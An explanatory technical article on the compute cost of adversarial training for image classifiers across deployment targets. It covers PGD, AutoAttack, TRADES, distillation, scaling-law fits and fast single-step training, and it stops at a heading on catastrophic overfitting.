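# The compute cost of adversarial training across many deployment targets, and what distillation and weight sharing save

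## What are adversarial training, distillation and a deployment target?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered versions. This takes a lot of compute because the attack has to run throughout training. An organisation that puts the same classifier on phones, cameras and servers usually needs a network of a different size for each, and if it trains them separately, it has to run the attack for every network.

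Distillation and weight sharing could lower that compute cost. Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Weight sharing trains a single large network that contains many smaller usable networks. How much either saves depends on what one counts as a cost and how hard one tests the resulting models.

Nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Results on such small images may not carry over to high-resolution images or other kinds of data.

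### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and for every one they tried, they found a very small change to the pixels that produced a different label. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled several of them "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

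A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each). A perturbation limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If these changes make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog", the changed photograph is an adversarial example at that limit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR images. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 often write it as 0.031.

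Let $x$ be the original image, $c$ its correct class and $\epsilon$ the limit. An image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier's highest-scoring class for $z$ is not $c$ and $\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The maximum norm, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, measures the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value by up to $\epsilon$.

That last point explains much of the damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a unit that sums $n$ weighted inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random shifts would largely cancel. For the cat photograph at 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range.

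### The min-max objective

Szegedy and colleagues already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with a one-step attack. The formulation that later work mostly follows comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

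Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, for example all those within 8/255. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data.

The inner step of the formula, the maximisation, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change to the image that increases the loss most. The outer step, the minimisation, keeps the changed image fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. Training alternates between the two steps for every batch of images. The search must start again with each batch because the weights have changed, which makes the changes found earlier out of date. In ordinary data augmentation, by contrast, a programmer can choose the rotations and crops in advance.

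Adversarial training treats the damaged image as fixed while adjusting the weights, although changing the weights also changes which image is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justify this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. For smooth functions, it shows that the gradient taken at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not perfectly smooth and the inner search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

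If the inner maximum were exact, a low enough loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed change to it could fool the network. In practice, training estimates the maximum with a search that can miss such changes, so a low loss is weaker evidence of robustness when the search is less thorough.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from a random point within the limit, it repeats the update

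$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the allowed region. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss.)

For example, the update might apply to a colour value that was originally 120 and that the random start has moved to 125. The limit is 8 and the step size is 2.

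1. Gradient. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the rate at which the loss would change with each of the 3,072 values. For this one, say, the rate is +0.003.
2. Sign. The attack throws away the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, here +1.
3. Step. The value moves by 2 in that direction, to 127.
4. Projection. The allowed range is 112 to 128, so 127 stands. Another step the same way would give 129, and the projection would return it to 128.

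All the other values move in the same pass, each by its own sign. Using only the sign of the gradient suits the maximum norm because each value has its own allowance, and moving one value less does not leave more room for another. On a locally straight loss surface, the best move therefore changes every value by its full allowance. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step of size $\epsilon$. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one because the surface is not straight.

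In the notation PGD-k, k is the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7, using a step size of 2 and a limit of 8. Each step takes one attack pass, which is a forward and a backward pass that improve the attack without updating the weights. These attack passes account for the extra compute that adversarial training needs.

To test how well PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The attacks ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

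### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret unless the attack and the limit are also given. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a limit of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture can reach a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes that loss as a common trade-off.

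The falling figures point to a measurement problem. Strictly, robust accuracy should count only images for which no damaging change exists within the limit. But when one attack fails to find such a change, a better attack might still succeed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

The bound from PGD can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the failures partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, making the network appear robust without changing any of its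 decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a given wrong class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, watching only the output scores.

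An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so accuracy against the ensemble can be lower than accuracy against any single attack. For one defence from 2020, the two most successful attacks left 35.9% and 35.4% of images correctly classified, and the ensemble left 34.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy attack alone left 79.7% of images correctly classified, while the full set of attacks left 40.2%. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fared much better, since its 44.0% was not far below what PGD had already found. The conjecture Mądry and colleagues made about gradient attacks therefore looks reasonable for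 their own kind of model, but this doesn't justify trusting PGD on a new one.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020), which uses AutoAttack for every entry, and they also invite attacks designed against particular defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 from that leaderboard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detection algorithms pick out the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair objection to using robust accuracy to predict whether real attacks will succeed. It matters less when comparing two classifiers under the same conditions, which any claim about training with less compute requires.

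### Deployment targets

A deployment target is a device or service whose limits on memory, speed or energy call for a model of a particular size. In *Once-for-All*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019) use "deployment scenario" for much the same thing, a hardware platform together with an efficiency constraint. Their example is an app that must run on both a new Samsung Note10 with a dedicated neural-network chip and a five-year-old Samsung S6 with a much slower processor. Because the constraint is part of the definition, the same phone can be one target when its battery is full and another when it is low.

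Designers fit a network to a target mainly by changing its width and depth. Width is the number of channels in a layer, or how many features the layer computes at each position in the image. Depth is the number of layers. In a standard convolutional layer, computation grows with the product of incoming and outgoing channels, so halving the width throughout cuts computation to roughly a quarter, while halving the depth cuts it roughly in half. A server can run a wide, deep network. A phone has to respond quickly without draining its battery. A security camera may have less memory than either and have to process many frames a second. On-chip memory and the number of arithmetic units also differ between devices, so two targets with similar budgets may work best with different networks.

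FLOPs are the floating-point operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a computation requires, regardless of which machine runs it. A GPU hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. GPU hours are comparable only when the hardware and software are the same.

Adversarial training is especially difficult for small networks. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because the boundary must clear the whole box of allowed changes around each training image, not just put the image on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Robustness is therefore hardest to obtain on the targets with the tightest limits.

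### Distillation

Distillation is a way to improve a small network, the student, by training it to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher is trained first. The student then learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all the classes, whereas ordinary training would give it only the correct label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

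The probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers carry information that a label alone does not. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that when several classes have high probabilities, the image may lie close to a boundary between them.

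The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that for one photograph the teacher's probabilities are 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. One student answers 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05; another answers 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Ordinary training on the label "cat" would score the two students equally, as both give cat 0.60. The KL divergence is about 0.02 for the student that leans towards dog and 0.09 for the student that takes trucks too seriously. (Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. It differs from this divergence only by an amount that the student cannot affect, so the training is the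 same.)

When a teacher is very confident, its probabilities for wrong answers are almost zero, so the student can learn little from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the output scores by a constant called the temperature, $T$, before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003 at a temperature of 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 4. The teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. The training loss often also includes a smaller term for the correct label. In that case, the distillation term needs to be multiplied by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink by that factor as the temperature rises.

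Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone without regularisation, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single output bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on other digits.

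Distilling an ordinarily trained teacher gives the student accuracy on clean images but no robustness to attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an ordinarily trained network with 94.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 into MobileNetV2, a compact design for mobile devices. The student's accuracy was 93.53% on clean images and 0.0% under the PGD-20 attack. Robustness distillation therefore starts from an adversarially trained teacher and usually trains the student on attacked inputs.

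## Why does adversarial training cost several times as much as ordinary training?

The attack passes make each training step take several times as much compute. Robust networks also tend to be larger than ordinary ones and to train for longer on more images, and these increases multiply together.

### The cost of one training step

Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass on each batch of images, then updates the weights. PGD-k adds k attack passes before the update, each with its own forward and backward pass. If each attack pass takes as much compute as an ordinary training step, adversarial training takes k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, which is 8 times for PGD-7 and 11 times for PGD-10. The attack passes must run one after another because each starts from the images the last one produced, so splitting a batch across more processors does not reduce the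 number of sequential passes.

The k + 1 count is too high for a well-written program, because an attack pass does less work than an update. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. An update needs three calculations there:

1. The forward pass multiplies the input by the weights.
2. The backward pass multiplies the gradient arriving from the next layer by the same weights. This shows how the loss depends on the layer's input, which the earlier layers need to know.
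3. The backward pass also multiplies the arriving gradient by the stored input. This shows how the loss depends on the layer's weights.

All three take about the same number of operations, so each can count as one unit. An attack pass needs only the first two, since it changes the image and leaves the weights alone. One step of PGD-k training therefore costs 2k units for the attack and 3 for the update, against 3 for an ordinary step:

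$$\frac{2k+3}{3}$$

This gives 17/3, or about 5.7 times, for PGD-7, and 23/3, or about 7.7 times, for PGD-10. The saving depends on computing only the gradient with respect to the image in each attack pass. A program that also computes the weight gradients in those passes and throws them away still uses 11 times the compute of ordinary training for PGD-10.

Published compute figures do not all follow the same convention. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the relative compute for PGD-1, PGD-2 and PGD-3 training as 1, 1.5 and 2, which matches the k + 1 count. The finer count would give 1, 1.4 and 1.8.

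### What TRADES adds

Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 models use TRADES, a training loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to balance clean and robust accuracy:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the set of class probabilities the network outputs for an image $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises changes in the network's output when the attack alters the image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The attack searches for the altered image whose output differs most from the clean image's output, so it never uses the label.

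Having to process the clean image as well makes each step more expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, break down the cost of TRADES with PGD-10 as follows:

- 20 units for the ten attack passes;
- 1 unit for a forward pass on the clean image, which gives the attack something to compare against;
- 2 units for forward passes on the clean and attacked images to compute the loss;
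- 4 units for the backward pass, which covers two images instead of one.

The total is 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary training step. PyTorch's operation counter gave the same figure. Reusing the first clean pass would save one unit. With k attack steps, the same breakdown gives (2k + 7)/3 times the compute of an ordinary training step.

| Attack steps | Equal passes, k + 1 | No weight gradients in the attack | TRADES |
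|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

On these figures, TRADES with ten steps uses 17% more compute than plain PGD-10 training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, put the difference at 8%. They describe TRADES as adding a single forward pass and appear to count weight gradients in every attack pass, which makes the attack a larger part of the total.

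Estimates of the overall slowdown vary much more than this. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Propagation is Better*, give 3 to 40 times, while Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute. On the simple count, a factor of 40 would take about 39 attack steps, far more than the usual 7 or 10. Some methods cut the attack to a single step or share its gradients with the weight update, and *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) claims that its method needs nearly the same compute as ordinary training.

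### Larger networks, more images and longer schedules

A small network cannot learn to classify some training images robustly, however it is trained. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 models of each of four architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each model after the pass through the training data that left it most robust. All 60 MobileNetV2 models failed on the same 8,979 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and is 10 times as wide as its base design. Larger networks learned most of the images that MobileNetV2 could not, so bad labels cannot be the main explanation.

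*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) covers adversarial training of two language model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, against an attack that searches for harmful strings of text. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but training them still took more compute in total.

More data helps too, even when it is synthetic. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, losses, attack lengths and schedules, some with a million extra images from a generative model. The extra images, the choice of loss and the network size were the strongest predictors of robust accuracy. With the extra images, the choice of loss mattered less and size mattered more. The models trained for either 100 or 400 epochs, and the longer schedule alone quadruples the compute.

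Bartoldson and colleagues went much further, training their best model, a WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million images, about seven-eighths of them synthetic. This was equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set. The model reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, roughly three percentage points above the previous record.

They estimate the compute for a run like this as

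$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The usual estimate for a language model is $6ND$, with $D$ counted in tokens (pieces of text). The constant is so much larger partly because a TRADES step costs 27 units instead of 3. The rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 operations per weight instead of 2.

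The attack accounts for little of the total compute. WideResNet-94-16 has about 365 million weights, estimated from shallower networks in the same family, so by the formula its training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Ordinary training of a WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million weights, for 100 epochs would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. The robust model therefore took roughly 9,000 times as much compute. TRADES with PGD-10 contributes a factor of 9, the larger network a factor of 10 and the additional training images a factor of 100.

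### Robust overfitting and early stopping

As adversarial training continues, a network's robust accuracy often falls on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse.

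In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. The peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update). The same thing happened on other datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, robust accuracy at 4/255 peaked at 37.3% and averaged 14.5% over the last five epochs.

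Early stopping ends training near the peak, which gives a better model for less compute. The CIFAR-10 experiment ran past epoch 150, when the learning rate fell again, so stopping soon after epoch 100 would have saved about a third of the run or more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports peaks at epochs 86 and 88 of 400 for CIFAR-10 training without generated images. Stopping there would cut the compute by almost 80%.

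To find the peak, the developer has to attack a set of held-out images throughout training. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the compute needed for PGD-10 training on 50,000. But many developers run the whole schedule and then pick the best saved copy of the weights, which gets them the accuracy but saves no compute.

Rice and colleagues also found that early stopping matched most of the gains claimed for newer training methods. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 56.8% robust accuracy, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES. TRADES also overfitted, falling from 55.9% to 49.4% in their own run. They chose the best point using the test images, so the peak figures are slightly optimistic, but this is unlikely to explain drops of six to eight points. Neither regularisation nor data augmentation did better than early stopping on its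 own, although adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better peak.

Early stopping no longer saves compute when training uses enough generated images. In the experiments with 20 million generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the best model appeared at the end of training, and short runs left the network undertrained. The recipes that give the highest robust accuracy therefore need their full training schedules.

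### Measured costs

Debenedetti and colleagues report that one of their larger CIFAR-10 runs took more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU hours. The run used TRADES with ten attack steps for 400 epochs. (They call the network WideResNet-76-10, which is not among the sizes they tested, so they probably meant 70-16.) At the ratio of 27 units to 3, ordinary training of the same network for the same number of epochs would have taken around 170 GPU hours.

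For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues built AdvXL, which trains a network first on billions of small images under a weak attack, then on far fewer full-size images under a stronger one. Their largest model, ViT-g, has about a billion weights and trained on DataComp-1B, a set of roughly 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, and used about 12 times as much compute. Training on every image at full size under the strong attack would have taken about 20 times more compute still. The researchers say training at this scale takes on the order of thousands of processor-days.

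They put the compute for ViT-g at 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which looks like less than the CIFAR-10 record needed, but the figure probably leaves out the backward passes. ConvNeXt-L, another model in their comparison, needs about 34 billion multiply-and-add operations to process one full-size image. Multiplying that by its 384 million training images and by four forward passes, three for the attack and one for the update, already gives the 5.3 × 10¹⁹ that they list, without any backward passes. ViT-g would come to about 3 × 10²¹ operations if counted the way Bartoldson and colleagues do, or twice the CIFAR-10 record.

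*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Training the robust version, ΔCLIP, took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a cluster of 256 Google AI chips with two cores each, or about 43,000 chip hours. The paper then used ΔCLIP as the vision component of Δ²LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Training this second model took much less compute because it started from trained models and updated relatively few weights.

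| Model | Attack steps | Hardware | Time | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10, with TRADES | 4 V100 | over 16 days | over 1,500 |
| ΔCLIP | 2, then 3, then 4 | TPU v4-512 | about 7 days | about 43,000 |
| Δ²LLaVA, after ΔCLIP | 5 | 32 A5000 | about 1.5 days | about 1,150 |

Attack steps are a better basis for comparison than hours because the processors differ. ΔCLIP was trained on 5.12 billion small images with two attack steps each, which takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training, and on only 128 million large images with four. Developers of large models can seldom spend 8 or 9 times the compute of ordinary training, as is normal on CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) cut PGD from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments, explicitly to reduce computation.

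Another way to avoid the cost is to fine-tune an existing model briefly. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes doing this with InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model with about 20 billion parameters, on a single machine with four H100 processors. The fine-tuning used two attack steps and 9,000 batches of 24 images, or 216,000 images. Robustness gained this way may not extend far beyond the fine-tuning data. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, the best CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet had 12.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 on a dataset of car photographs, while ΔCLIP had 88.0%. ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on different data, so its longer adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

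### What the scaling fits predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted one to their best CIFAR-10 results and found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack grows in proportion to FLOPs to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute would then raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, while the electricity bill would grow almost ninefold. The exponent is rounded to a single digit, so the true gain could be up to about 50% larger or smaller. The estimate also calls for caution because their reproduction of one published recipe reached 59.92%, compared with 63.58% in the original paper, and because they note that the trend was considerably better for models trained with synthetic images.

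Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of network size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. According to the fit, when the images are good, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for the compute available. A network with 267 million weights set the 2023 record, but one with 79 million weights scored about one point higher with the same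 compute.

The fit also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 current high-end graphics processors. That is nearly a billion times the compute of the paper's best run, so the estimate is better read as a sign that scaling alone is impractical than as a forecast.

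Part of the ceiling seems to come from the test images. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and often they could not name the right class either. If people recognised all the other images, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding them raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three insiders are a small sample, but the finding suggests that some of the compute used to pursue higher scores at 8/255 goes towards invalid images.

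The ImageNet results are more encouraging. AdvXL gained 11.4 points for 12 times the compute, and its developers saw no sign of saturation at 5.12 billion training images. Much of the gain appears to depend on new and varied data. Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20 when both trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points when both also trained on a collection ten times larger. These results use a limit of 4/255 and real photographs, so they do not contradict the CIFAR-10 ceiling. They do show that the slow progress on CIFAR-10 may not apply elsewhere.

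According to the fit by Bartoldson and colleagues, a network half the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on more images, which raises total compute by only about 10%. The extra compute grows as the network shrinks further. The smallest network in the fit had 6 million weights, so the prediction is least certain for the very small models that phones and cameras need.

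## How much cheaper can a single adversarial training run be made?

A developer who needs robust models for many deployment targets can always train each one separately, so any scheme for sharing compute has to use less of it than the most efficient good set of separate runs. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers cut the compute for one run from about seven times that of ordinary training to twice or less. The runs that use less compute are usually less robust, and some can lose all their robustness within a single epoch.

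### Free adversarial training

Ordinary training already does most of the work of an attack pass, and one more calculation at the first layer gives the gradient with respect to the image. The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* uses this to get an attack step and a weight update from the same pass:

1. Take a batch of images and add the change $\delta$ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradients for both the weights and the images.
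3. Update the weights. Also move each value of $\delta$ by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it back into the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has served $m$ times, then move on to the next batch.

Unlike in PGD, the weights change after every attack step, so each step uses a gradient computed with slightly older weights. Repeating every batch $m$ times would multiply the compute by $m$, so the method divides the number of epochs by $m$. With $m = 8$, a 200-epoch schedule is cut to 25 passes through the dataset, with the same total number of weight updates.

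On CIFAR-10, free training of a WideResNet with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8%, about a point higher than that of the PGD-7 model, and its clean accuracy was 86.0%, about a point lower. On CIFAR-100, free training did better than PGD-7 on both measures. The choice of $m$ matters. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 33.9%, and repeating each batch many times lowers clean accuracy even in ordinary training.

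### Single-step training from a random start

Free training takes almost no longer than a 13-hour ordinary run, but entrants in DAWNBench, a public competition for fast training, had already used ordinary training to produce accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, applied the competition's techniques to adversarial training with a one-step attack. They suspected that free training works mainly because each attack starts from a nonzero change to the input. So for their attack they chose the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, and started it from a random point.

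For each batch, their attack draws a random change within the limit, computes one gradient, moves every value by 1.25 times the limit and clips the total change to the limit. With a limit of 8, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random change takes it to 113, an upward step of 10 takes it to 123. If the random change takes it to 125, the same step takes it to 135, and clipping returns it to 128. Some values therefore stop short of the edge of the allowed range, whereas FGSM without a random start moves every value to the edge. With one attack pass and one update per batch, an epoch takes at most about twice the compute of an ordinary epoch.

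Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and tested them with PGD-50, restarted ten times. Robust accuracy was 0.0% when each training perturbation started at zero and 44.0% when it started at a random point. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, as free training does, gave 42.4%, which supports their suspicion that free training benefits from its nonzero start. With a random start, raising the step size from 8 to 10 increased robust accuracy to 46.1%, but raising it to 16 reduced it to 0.0%.

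A stronger attack might still have broken these models, so Wong and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks and checked them with an exact solver, which can prove that no allowed change to an image alters a network's answer. With changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Exact checks are too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence that those networks are robust still comes from testing them with attacks.

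### What accounts for the six-minute run

The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 after 6.34 minutes on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The original PGD-7 code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware, about 780 times as long. Most of that gap is not due to the attack. Wong and colleagues also ran PGD-7 and free training with the fast settings and measured how long each took to reach 45%.

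| Method | Settings | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | Original | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8 | Original | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7 | Fast | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | Fast | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Single-step, random start | Fast | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

With the same settings, single-step training was only 2.8 times faster than PGD-7. Its epochs each took about a quarter of the time, but it needed 15 of them instead of 10. Free training lost its advantage over PGD-7 because it gained less from the shorter schedule.

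The settings themselves made PGD-7 training 284 times faster. The number of epochs fell by a factor of about 20, largely because of a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a high peak and then falls back to zero. The time per epoch fell by a factor of about 14, partly because of mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and partly because the fast runs used a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18. The paper does not separate these two effects on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, mixed precision alone cut single-step training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours and free training from 52.2 to 38.8 hours, a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. The smaller network therefore probably accounts for most of the drop in time per epoch.

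The 45% target also favours the quickest method. PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 68.8 minutes when run for 40 epochs with the fast settings, while the best single-step run reached 46.1% in 12.2 minutes. Single-step training took less than a fifth of the time but was 4.6 points less robust, so the paper's claim that it is as effective as PGD holds only against older PGD results. Its speed is still a major advantage for a developer with many targets, since 50 runs of about six minutes each would take just over five hours on one card.

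On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12.1 hours on four of the same cards, or about 49 GPU hours. Free training reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours, with better clean accuracy (64.4% versus 60.9%). The faster run again combined several changes, including mixed precision and smaller images early in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

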